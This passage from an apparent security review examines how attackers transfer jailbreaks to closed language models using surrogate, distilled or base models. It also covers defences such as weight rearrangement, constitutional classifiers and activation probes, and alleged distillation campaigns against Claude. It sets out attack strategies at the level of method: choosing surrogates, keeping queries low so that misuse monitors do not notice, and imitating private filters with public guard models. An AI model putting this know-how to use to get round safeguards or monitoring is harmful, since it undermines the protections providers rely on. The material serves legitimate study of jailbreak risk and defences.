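Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (*PAL*, 2024) tested a hybrid attack that uses a public model, Vicuna 7B, to suggest changes to a suffix and the target's responses to choose which changes to keep. They ran it with an untuned Vicuna and with one they kept tuning on the target's responses. Mu, He and colleagues (*Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring*, 2024) tuned Llama 3 8B on a target's answers to harmless instructions, much as Angell and colleagues did. Shah, Sharma and colleagues (*LoFT*, 2023) tuned two Vicuna models on answers to questions that resembled the harmful requests.

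The table gives success rates in percent. "Suffix" means the search that Zou and colleagues introduced, and AutoDAN is a method that produces readable prompts.

| Study | Target | Attack | Untuned surrogate | Tuned on the target's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitawarin and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Hybrid | 48 | 42 |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | Hybrid | 78 | 84 |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | GPT-3.5, November 2023 | Hybrid | 70 | 74 |
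| Shah and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Suffix | 4.9 | 14.6 |
| Shah and colleagues | GPT-4 | Suffix | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Shah and colleagues | Claude | Suffix | 0 | 0 |
| Mu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Suffix | 0 | 92 |
| Mu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | AutoDAN | 32 | 80 |
| Mu and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Suffix | 0 | 2 |
| Mu and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | AutoDAN | 30 | 50 |
| Mu and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, harder requests | AutoDAN | 3 | 5 |
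| Mu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | AutoDAN | 38 | 52 |

The changes range from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 92. Sitawarin and colleagues used 50 requests, so each of their differences amounts to two or three requests. On a stricter measure, which required the target to begin its answer with exactly the intended words, the tuned surrogate did slightly worse against all three targets. Tuning may have had little to add because the attack could already query the target up to 25,000 times per request and learn from the responses.

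The test on Llama 2 also included an attack with no surrogate, which succeeded on 26 percent of the requests. Using a ready-made surrogate raised the rate to 48 percent, but tuning that surrogate on the target lowered it to 42, so the copy was no improvement over the best alternative. However, Llama 2 is an open model, and it was tested without filters or account monitoring. On the two versions of GPT-3.5, the attack without a surrogate was TAP, a rewriting method similar to PAIR. The copy beat the better of TAP and the ready-made surrogate by about 4 percentage points on both versions.

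Extraction appears to help far more in Mu and colleagues' results, at least on GPT-3.5. On GPT-4o mini, the gain depended on the attack and almost disappeared on a set of more realistic requests. They counted a request as a success if any of three prompts worked. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, they also supplied the first word of the model's answer, which on its own succeeded only 2 percent of the time.

### Whether the gain comes from the target

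A tuned surrogate can improve for reasons unrelated to the target. Fine-tuning even on harmless data can make a model easier to attack by weakening its refusals. For example, in Mu and colleagues' study, none of the suffixes from the untuned Llama 3 surrogate worked on GPT-3.5, but the suffix search had also failed on the surrogate itself, so there was no working jailbreak to transfer. After tuning, the search succeeded on the surrogate every time.

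In a side experiment, they tuned Llama 3 on the public Alpaca dataset that had supplied the harmless instructions, apparently with the dataset's original answers instead of GPT-3.5's. Suffixes made on that model worked 50 percent of the time on GPT-3.5, compared with 92 percent for suffixes made on the model tuned on GPT-3.5's own answers. This suggests an attacker could have obtained more than half of the gain from a free download. However, an older OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers, so the dataset was still somewhat related to the target.

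The choice of starting model mattered even more. Mu and colleagues tuned four other models, including Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, on the same 20,000 answers from GPT-3.5. The suffix search succeeded on each of these copies at least 96 percent of the time, but none of the suffixes worked on GPT-3.5. Results varied widely even with the successful starting model. With a training method that teaches the copy to prefer the target's answers to its own, a copy made from 1,000 answers produced suffixes that worked 66 percent of the time, while suffixes from a copy made from 20,000 answers never worked.

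Shah and colleagues report headline gains of 39 points on ChatGPT, 7 on GPT-4 and 0.5 on Claude, all from surrogates tuned on answers from a model other than the target. A surrogate tuned on Claude's answers was the best for attacking both ChatGPT, where it reached 43.6 percent, and GPT-4. The gain on Claude came from a surrogate tuned on GPT-4's answers. Tuning on the target's own answers gained 10 points on ChatGPT and nothing on GPT-4 or Claude.

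Shah and colleagues think Claude's data worked best because the questions it wrote were closest to the harmful requests. They had also removed all refusals from the training answers, so every surrogate was trained to answer questions of this kind. Whatever the reason, if another company's answers work better than the target's, the target's provider can't prevent the attack by protecting its own outputs.

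To settle whether the gain comes from the student's resemblance to the teacher or from extra training in general, Angell and colleagues would need to train a second student on another model's answers to the same 52,000 instructions. If its jailbreaks transferred to the original teacher as well as the first student's did, the gain would come from extra training in general.

### Stronger alternatives to a copy

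An untuned surrogate also looks worse when researchers use it badly. Shah and colleagues made suffixes on a group of four untuned public models, and these succeeded against ChatGPT 20.8 percent of the time. Suffixes made on their two Vicuna models, which were tuned on ChatGPT's own answers, succeeded 14.6 percent of the time.

Better search methods have made a larger difference. For example, *TAO-Attack* reached a success rate of 82 percent on GPT-3.5 using an untuned Vicuna. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) uses untuned public models such as Llama 3 to search for prompts that produce any answer with the right meaning. On GPT-3.5, it reached 82.5 percent for one set of requests and 93.0 percent for another. On GPT-4 Turbo, it reached 69.0 percent for the second set. These rates are as high as most that Mu and colleagues got from copies, though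 the requests and judges differ.

Attackers can also choose a public model as a surrogate instead of training one. *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1* (2024) describes a jailbreaking competition method whose designers picked the public models with outputs most like the target's. *SALSA* (2026) combines several public models by training a generator on suffixes made against Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The suffixes it generated also worked on models outside those three families, including closed ones.

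An attacker may not need a surrogate. PAIR, which refines its prompts by querying the target, succeeded on 84 percent of Mu and colleagues' requests to GPT-3.5. Attacks using their best copy of the target succeeded on 92 percent, so the copy added at most 8 percentage points against a provider that wasn't monitoring queries.

The copy-based attack's real advantage was that it drew less attention. A public jailbreak detector flagged an average of 27.4 queries per request from PAIR and 3.1 from the copy-based attack. If the provider had a 5 percent chance of acting on each flagged query, PAIR would avoid any action on about 25 percent of requests and the copy-based attack on about 85 percent. These figures exclude the 20,000 harmless queries needed to make the copy, which a provider might notice for other reasons. An attack using an untuned surrogate draws just as little attention, so this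 advantage supports using a surrogate, but making a copy only where public models fail.

### How far an imitation is from the original

An exact copy of the target might help an attacker a lot, even if imitations help little. Sitawarin and colleagues also ran an improved suffix search directly on Llama 2 7B, as someone with its weights could. After 1,000 steps, the model began its answer with the intended words on 94 percent of requests. By the same measure, their hybrid attack succeeded on 38 percent with an untuned Vicuna as the stand-in and 36 percent with a tuned one.

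Meade and colleagues gained only 4 points from suffixes made on the larger Llama 2 itself. Sitawarin and colleagues used a better search and made a separate suffix for each request, whereas Meade and colleagues wanted suffixes that worked on many requests. An exact copy can therefore help an attacker very little or a great deal, depending on the method.

Most of the copy's value came from unlimited practice. When Sitawarin and colleagues replaced the gradient with random changes, the search on Llama 2 still reached 78 percent. It tested hundreds of thousands of candidates, which is easy on one's own computer but would be slow and conspicuous through a monitored service. An imitation allows just as much practice, but this only helps if the imitation reacts to altered prompts as the target does.

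Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how often that is true of public models. They wanted to know whether researchers can explain a closed model by studying an open one. Their main test used yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they calculated how strongly a model favoured yes,

$$\ell = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

and then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt to see how much $\ell$ changed. Two models agree on predictions if their values of $\ell$ rise and fall together across questions. They agree on reasons if the same deletions move $\ell$ by similar amounts. The researchers scored both kinds of agreement as $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's can explain.

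Across all pairs of eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, median agreement was 0.72 on predictions and 0.45 on reasons. Between open and closed models, the medians were 0.67 and 0.40. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on reasons dropped to 0.17. Random variation can't explain the low scores, since repeated runs on the same model agreed at 0.91 or better.

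The conference abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* says that agreement on predictions "substantially overstates" agreement in behaviour. The full paper shows that much of this gap comes from shared knowledge, since two models that both know the right answers will favour yes on the same questions, which inflates their agreement on predictions. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, median agreement was 0.50 on predictions and 0.43 in behaviour. Among those whose answer was no, the medians were 0.41 and 0.43. The models still agree only moderately on how a sentence affects the answer, and very little on how a single word does.

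Chlenski and colleagues could also examine the internals of the open models. A deletion tended to disturb different models' representations by similar amounts (0.84), but the models differed in how closely the disturbance lined up with the direction that separates yes from no (0.20). Their attention patterns, which record how much weight each part of the prompt receives, were very similar (0.90) but barely predicted which deletions mattered.

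These results bear on extraction because a student learns from the target's answers, while a jailbreak depends on how those answers change when the prompt changes. Meade and colleagues' student likewise copied a chatbot's refusals but not its resistance to suffixes. The low agreement on single words would also help explain why nonsense suffixes, which depend on exact wording, transfer worse than persuasive framings. But Chlenski and colleagues studied classification questions, not jailbreaks, and none of their surrogates had been trained to imitate the target from its answers. Distillation may raise agreement on reasons as well as predictions. The study also left out Claude and GPT-5 models because those services don't provide the probabilities that the method needs.

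### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares three groups of attackers on a service with all its safeguards running: one that prepares on a copy of the target, one that has the best public models, and one that has no surrogate. Such an experiment would give each group the same harmful requests and the same number of live attempts, and would end an attacker's run when the provider detected it.

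The groups without a copy could use the same number of harmless queries to choose the most suitable public model or learn the target's style. Adding a fourth group, with an imitation of another company's model, would show whether the copy's advantage came from imitating the target in particular or from the extra training.

People would have to judge whether the replies actually helped. Reliably telling a success rate of 30 percent from one of 20 percent would also take roughly 300 separate requests in each group, about six times as many as Sitawarin and colleagues used.

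A provider has the real weights, so it could first run a simpler test in which a trusted team prepares attacks on the model itself and sends them to the live service. If the real weights gave little advantage over the best public model, an imitation made through queries would be unlikely to do better with the same attacks. If they gave a large advantage, the provider would still have to test an imitation to find out how much of that advantage an outsider could get.

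## Open-weight models that share weights or training data with the target

The experiments on copies mostly compared an attacker's own imitation with a public model that had no particular connection to the target, but some public models are connected to a closed model. A company may have made its closed product by fine-tuning an open-weight model that anyone can download. Or a developer may have trained an open-weight model partly on a closed model's answers, which makes the public model a loose imitation of the closed one. In both cases an attacker can get some of the benefit of a copy without querying the target.

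### Products fine-tuned from a public model

Because training a language model from scratch is expensive, many companies fine-tune an open-weight base model on their own data and sell access to the result. Customers can't see the fine-tuned weights, so the product is a closed model. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) studied an attacker who has the base model but can't query the product before the final attempt.

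Researchers fine-tuned eight public chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters separately on each of five datasets, two of general instructions, two of programming and one of mathematics. The resulting 40 variants stood in for commercial products. They still refused nearly all harmful requests asked directly, so the fine-tuning had not simply broken their safeguards.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the five variants of each base. All three columns use the suffix search that Zou and colleagues introduced. In the last column, the attacker ran the search on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B together, regardless of the target's base.

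| Base of the target | Search on the target itself | Search on the target's base | Search on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.8 | 25.0 | 38.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.2 | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.0 | 24.2 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 64.6 | 25.2 | 23.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 57.0 | 17.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.0 | 31.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 41.8 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 68.6 | 40.8 | 21.4 |
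| Average | 55.0 | 23.9 | 13.9 |

The target's own base was the better surrogate in seven of the eight rows, though only barely for DeepSeek. The fixed pair did better only for Llama 2 7B. That pair is Llama 2 7B and a version of Vicuna fine-tuned from Llama 2, so the attacker was using two models related to the target instead of one. The same pair was nearly useless against variants of Llama 2 13B, which has the same name and developer but separately trained weights.

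Tan and colleagues count a prompt as successful only if it works on both the base and the variant. This may understate the success rate of attacks that weren't developed on the base, since an attacker doesn't care whether the prompt also works there.

With this search, a perfect copy of the product would have achieved an average success rate about 31 points higher than the base did. But the search is old, and a stronger attack that the researchers designed averaged 73.6 percent on the same requests using only public models. That is more than the old search achieved on the target itself. Most of these successes seem to be real. Two people read 50 of the replies that the automatic judge had counted as harmful, and found specific, usable content in 37 and vague or incomplete content in the other 13.

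The researchers also let the stronger attack learn from the product's responses, which raised its average success rate against the variants of Llama 2 7B from 69.6 to 79.4 percent. So information about the particular target added about 10 points. The attacker got that information by sending jailbreaks and seeing which ones worked. Misuse monitoring is meant to catch this, but a system that looks for people copying the model might not notice it.

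### How much the right base matters

The paper's two versions report very different results on this question. In the earlier version, prompts made on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 54 to 69 percent of requests to its variants, while prompts made on five other bases succeeded on 0 to 4 percent. In the revised version, many combinations of unrelated bases and targets exceeded 60 percent. The target's own base was still usually the best choice, but prompts made on Qwen 7B worked better on DeepSeek's variants than on Qwen's own.

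Several details of the attack changed between versions, so the cause is uncertain. One likely reason is that the earlier version chose tokens by gradient, as the suffix search does, while the revised version used a different search that produced fairly natural text. Readable prompts also transferred better than nonsense suffixes to the newer closed models.

The attacker has little need for a copy of the target model. Almost any good public model will do if the attack transfers widely, and if it transfers only within a model family, the attacker needs the right base model, which is free to download.

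Fine-tuning apparently leaves much of a base model's internal organisation in place, which helps explain why the base is a good surrogate for models fine-tuned from it. Tan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the base's internal activity to predict which jailbreaks would still work after fine-tuning. At the last layer of Llama 2 7B, the predictions were right about 77 percent of the time. Gupta and colleagues compared related models and also found that fine-tuning left much of this organisation in place.

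A classifier can predict transfer without identifying anything an attacker can use. Two more complex classifiers predicted transfer slightly better, but when the researchers used them to guide the attack, it succeeded only 2 or 3 percent of the time.

The weakness also survived preference training added after the fine-tuning, though the attack success rate fell by 5 to 13 points, depending on the base model. The rate was between 52 and 64 percent on two 70-billion-parameter models, but the researchers fine-tuned those by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. They acknowledge that full fine-tuning might weaken the inheritance. The other variants were trained with only one pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples. Changing the number of passes made little difference in the one case they tested, but a company that trains its product for much longer could end up with a model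 further from the base.

### The identity of the base as the secret

Extraction resistance doesn't stop an attacker who sends the target no queries until the final attempt. The company also can't withdraw the base model, because somebody else published it, but it can try to hide which one it used.

Suppose that an attack made on the right base succeeds with chance $a$, one made on a wrong base succeeds with chance $b$, and the attacker picks the right base with chance $q$. A single attempt then succeeds with chance

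$$qa + (1-q)b$$

In the earlier version's results for Llama 2 7B, $a$ averages 60 percent and $b$ about 1 percent. An attacker who guesses among the six bases succeeds about 11 percent of the time, and one who identifies the base correctly nine times in ten succeeds about 54 percent of the time. Keeping the base secret therefore protects the target a great deal here, but it would protect it much less if the attack transferred widely. If $a$ were 70 percent and $b$ were 50 percent, for example, guessing would succeed about 53 percent of the time and identification about 68 percent.

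It is hard for a company to hide which base model it used. Tan and colleagues note that companies often advertise it, and give the programming tools Replit and Phind as examples. They also cite methods that identify an undisclosed base with over 90 percent accuracy from the product's answers alone. An attacker who can't identify the base can still prepare one prompt on each popular base and send them all, which takes six attempts in this example.

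The researchers propose a defence that makes knowing the base model less useful to an attacker. Before fine-tuning, the company reorders the base model's artificial neurons and scales some weights up and others down to compensate, which leaves all the model's answers unchanged. The company then fine-tunes the altered model and keeps the changes secret.

Across the eight bases, this reduced the average success rate of the researchers' own attack from 75.9 to 26.1 percent. The best of six existing defences reduced it only to about 59 percent, and a filter for unnatural text had no effect. Ordinary performance changed little. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 28.3 to 29.3 percent, while the share of syntactically valid code fell from 83.1 to 80.0 percent on one programming task and from 100.0 to 96.1 percent on another. Each guess at the rearrangement took an attacker about 12 hours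 of GPU time, and the best of ten guesses succeeded 29.9 percent of the time on average.

It isn't clear why this works. The rearranged model responds to every input exactly as the public one does, jailbreaks included, so all the protection must arise during the fine-tuning that follows. Reordering the neurons shouldn't matter even then, because ordinary training would produce the same model with its neurons in a different order. That leaves the scaling, which does change how training proceeds. Oddly, the defended variants also resisted the attack better than many variants of unrelated bases did. If the defence only made a product less like its base, the product should be no safer than one built on an unrelated base. Perhaps the defence also makes the product harder to jailbreak in general, as Wertheizer and colleagues' training seems to have done. Attacking the defended variants directly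 would help to settle this.

If the defence holds up, extraction becomes more valuable to the attacker, as with image classifiers trained to resist attacks from public models. The most a copy of the product could add rises from 24 points to 74.

### Open-weight models trained on a closed model's answers

A public model can also resemble a closed one without sharing any of its weights, if its developer trained it on the closed model's answers. Vicuna, trained on ChatGPT's outputs, is an early example. The most detailed recent allegations of such training come from Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

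Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had collected nearly 29 million more since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) put the figure for Alibaba at over 151 million between May and July and extended the accusations to seven laboratories. The June and September counts cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

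| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
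| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | none | no count | |

Zhipu developed the risk framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from firms that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. If that is true, limits on SenseTime's own accounts would not have stopped it from getting those transcripts.

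Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 are the only released models that Anthropic names by version as distilled from Claude. Anthropic also says that Zhipu used Claude to help prepare training data for its GLM models, and that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, trained on Claude's outputs. It says that Zhipu ran another campaign before the release of GLM 5.3, which mainly targeted a model from another American company and used Claude mostly to grade the answers.

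Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure, and that Xiaomi used it to judge the quality of other answers. The totals therefore overstate how many of Claude's answers became training examples.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If so, someone who developed a jailbreak on a downloaded Kimi model and tried it on Moonshot's hosted service might have been attacking Claude without knowing it.

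Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses.

Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by 25 June, according to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article quotes Tian Feng, former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that the accusations were meant to hold back China's AI industry and that distillation was a common technique. China's Ministry of Commerce made a similar argument on 9 September, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. It called the US government's claims of industrial-scale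 distillation groundless and described distillation as a neutral method that American companies use too. The ministry was responding to an advisory from several US agencies, not to Anthropic's longer report, which came out the next day, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

A student model resembles its teacher to the same degree whether or not the student's developer had permission to distill the teacher, so permission makes no difference to an attacker.

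### Whether one company's extraction helps every attacker

Angell and colleagues found that training a student on a teacher's harmless answers made jailbreaks prepared on the student transfer better to the teacher. If that also holds for large commercial models, and if a laboratory publishes the weights of a model it trained on Claude's answers, then anyone can download a surrogate already adjusted to Claude. Neither the allegations nor the distillation experiment establishes this inference. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, but a version that it offers only as a service could not be used as a white-box surrogate.

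If the inference is right, the marginal value of extraction becomes a misleading measure. It compares a private copy with the best public model, so the release of a distilled model makes it fall. A provider could find that a copy gives attackers almost no advantage and conclude that extraction doesn't matter for security, when the reason is that somebody has already extracted the model and published the result. The harm done by the extraction is instead

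$$\Delta = S(\text{public models, with the student}) - S(\text{public models, without it})$$

where $S$ is again the attacker's chance of success. Every attacker gains $\Delta$, including those who could never have afforded a copy, and the provider can't reverse it by improving its defences against copying later. By this reasoning, extraction resistance could protect the safeguards even if no jailbreaker ever tries to copy the model. But it would have to stop the companies that publish their models, because one successful campaign is enough.

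$\Delta$ might be small for several reasons. The students in the experiment learned from 52,000 answers. Alibaba's alleged campaign was about 2,900 times larger, but a commercial model also learns from an enormous amount of other text, and Claude's share of the total is unknown. A laboratory that distils several companies' models may also produce a student that isn't especially close to any of them.

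The teacher may also be out of date by the time an attacker downloads the student. Most of the campaigns in Anthropic's report targeted Claude Opus models, including versions 4.6 to 4.8. Anthropic says it had seen no attempts against its restricted Mythos models, and that Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber capabilities from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. An attacker using the student to jailbreak a newer Claude model has to rely on whatever that model shares with the older ones.

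Anthropic says the safeguards it builds into Claude don't carry over to models that others distil from it. A student with weak refusals would be a poor guide to which jailbreaks work on Claude, just as Qwen3 VL 235B was a poor guide in the prompt injection competition. In the distillation experiment, the researchers preserved each student's own refusals, but a laboratory in a hurry might not.

The transfer results described earlier can't settle the matter, because the Qwen models in those tests belonged to the 2, 2.5 and 3 series, not the versions that Anthropic names. A fairly simple experiment could. Researchers would prepare jailbreaks on an older and a newer Qwen model of similar size, and send both sets to Claude. Newer models may be better surrogates for everything, so the researchers would also send both sets to a closed model that Alibaba isn't suspected of distilling. If $T$ is the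 transfer rate, the part of the change that is specific to Claude is

$$\big[T_{\text{new}\to\text{Claude}} - T_{\text{old}\to\text{Claude}}\big] - \big[T_{\text{new}\to\text{other}} - T_{\text{old}\to\text{other}}\big]$$

Suppose transfer to Claude rises from 20 to 30 percent and transfer to the other model rises from 20 to 25 percent. Five of the ten percentage points would then be specific to Claude. A suitable comparison model would be hard to find, given how many companies the laboratories may have learned from.

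### Open models from the target's own developer

Developers of closed models sometimes also release related open-weight models. Google releases the Gemma models alongside Gemini, and OpenAI has released the gpt-oss models alongside its closed GPT models. In its paper on the first Gemma models, Google describes them as based on Gemini research and technology.

A developer can share far more of its closed model with its open one than an outsider could extract. It can reuse the training data and refusal examples, and it can distil the closed model without facing rate limits or needing fake accounts. When the developer publishes the distilled model, anyone can download it, however well the closed model resists extraction.

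Attacks don't always transfer between models from the same developer, as Meade and colleagues found with two sizes of Llama 2. In the earlier version of Tan and colleagues' paper, prompts made on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 worked on at most 4 percent of requests to variants of the 7-billion-parameter model. But an open sibling may already be so similar to the closed model that distillation would add little, as happened when Angell and colleagues distilled one Llama model into another. All of these experiments targeted open-weight models, so they don't show how well Gemma stands in for Gemini or gpt-oss for GPT.

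The developer has both sets of weights, so it is well placed to test before a release whether its open model would be a better surrogate for the closed one than another company's open model. It could prepare attacks on each open model, send them to the closed service, and compare the results. If its own model turned out to be a much better surrogate, the developer would have to decide whether to give it the same refusal training as the closed model. That training makes the open model harder to misuse directly, but it probably also makes it a better surrogate.

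## Safeguards that no public model imitates

An attacker can learn little about a closed service's filters from an open-weight model, even if that model resembles the one inside the service. Some providers train their filters on unpublished data to recognise a few especially dangerous subjects. An attacker who asks about those subjects could find a copy of the filter more useful than a copy of the model.

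### How constitutional classifiers work

The best-documented private filters are the constitutional classifiers that Anthropic developed to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To build the first version, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) started with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what the chatbot may discuss. The rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model with no safety training then wrote questions and answers covering the rules. The researchers added variety by translating and paraphrasing these examples and by rewriting them as known kinds of jailbreak.

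Finally, they fine-tuned two language models on the examples. One, the input classifier, reads the user's message. The other, the output classifier, reads the reply as the chatbot writes it. After every token, it estimates how likely the whole reply is to turn out harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate gets too high.

These filters can stop a jailbreak that works on a bare open-weight model. The jailbreak gets the model to answer despite its refusal training. But the answer must still contain the dangerous information to be useful to the attacker, and the output classifier checks for that information.

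Sharma and colleagues could measure the difference because a developer, unlike an outsider, can switch the filters off. They replayed a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system. With refusal training alone, about 14 percent of the prompts succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2 percent, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5 percent. In the earlier notation, where success against a service is $m \times g$, $m$ is 0.14 and $g$ is about 0.04, so the filters missed roughly one harmful exchange in 28.

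The 14 percent is unusually low for a model without filters, probably because many testers had softened their questions to get them past the classifiers. In a separate test that used automatically assembled jailbreaks about chemical weapons, an improved pair of classifiers cut the success rate from 86 percent to under 5 percent.

However, this protection applies only to the subjects that the filter covers. On other requests, $g$ is close to 1, and an open-weight surrogate is as useful as it would be without the filter.

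### Filters that read the model's own activity

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a newer version that is harder to imitate. One classifier now reads the question and the answer together, since some answers look harmless on their own. A much cheaper check, called a linear probe, runs first on every exchange. It calculates

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot\psi + b)$$

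where $\psi$ is the guarded model's internal activity as it writes, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability of harm. The probe costs almost nothing to run because the model produces $\psi$ anyway. It passed about 5.5 percent of real traffic on to the larger classifier, and the system then decided by a weighted average of the two scores.

No public model produces the same $\psi$. A probe that an attacker trained on an open-weight model might still flag many of the same texts, since models with different representations can compute similar functions. Nobody seems to have measured how well such a probe would predict the private probe's scores. Some evidence suggests that an ordinary text filter would be a poor substitute. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the probe's scores and an external classifier's than between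 the scores of two external classifiers.

Anthropic also uses Claude itself to detect misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after it replies. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The ratings help the provider decide which conversations people should review. An outsider who doesn't see the ratings can't use them to train a copy.

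### What the testers found, and what users paid

For the first version, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards of up to $15,000 for getting the protected model to answer ten questions about weapons. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The successful attacks did not use established jailbreaks that work on unfiltered models.

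But that prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built the improved classifiers, which raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7 percent. The testers had not attacked the improved version directly.

Cunningham and colleagues repeated the exercise on four systems, this time with eight questions. They call a vulnerability high-risk if it yields answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

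| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last system looks the strongest, but a single vulnerability is weak evidence. If its true rate had been the same as the first system's, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 percent chance of producing one or none. The evidence that it uses less computing is stronger, since it needed only 3.5 percent as much as the first system.

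The rewards may also have failed to attract the best attackers. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system, meaning one that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the reward programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic evidently doesn't consider its current safeguards sufficient for its next models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up.

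Refusal rates also depend on how broad the filter is. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when the company launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic accepted many false alarms to release the model sooner.

### Public guard models as stand-ins

An attacker who can't obtain the provider's filter can download a guard model, a model trained to label content as safe or unsafe, from one of several companies that publish them. How well it can stand in for the private filter depends partly on whether both enforce the same rules, and rules differ even among public guards. An overview in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) lists four subjects for Google's ShieldGemma, including hate and harassment, whereas WildGuard also covers misinformation, privacy and copyright.

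*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared the verdicts of three public guards. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.60. The kappa for Meta's Llama Guard was only 0.34 with one and 0.30 with the other. On sentences that older filters had passed, about two thirds of Llama Guard's warnings concerned intellectual property or privacy, so at least some of the disagreement came from differences in policy.

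Models agree much more when they work from the same instructions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave the open-weight Gemma 4 and the closed Gemini 3.5 the same example moderation decisions. On posts that moderators had acted on, the two models' agreement was 0.82 on a measure similar to kappa. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) found that open-weight reasoning models, given the written rules of the social network Bluesky, detected harmful posts as accurately as proprietary models.

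An attacker who knew a provider's rules could probably build a rough version of its filter from a public model, without using queries to copy the original. This version would be most reliable on ordinary messages. Jagielski and colleagues' copy of an image classifier matched the original much less closely on adversarial images, and the imitation filter may have the same weakness.

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, found an extreme case of poor transfer among public image guards. They altered harmless pictures so that a guard would wrongly flag them. The guard used to make the pictures flagged them 75.6 to 85.9 percent of the time, but the other three guards did so only 0.7 to 3.7 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the guards' different image encoders. Their attack causes false alarms, and pictures designed to slip past a guard might transfer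 better or worse than these did.

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, is the closest test for text. The researchers built chatbots from public models with filters on both inputs and outputs. On a set of questions about catastrophic weapons, conventional jailbreaks never succeeded against the best combination. An attack designed to defeat several layers succeeded 71 percent of the time when the attacker could see which layer had blocked each failed attempt. It succeeded 33 percent of the time when the researchers prepared it on one system and used it on another without that feedback.

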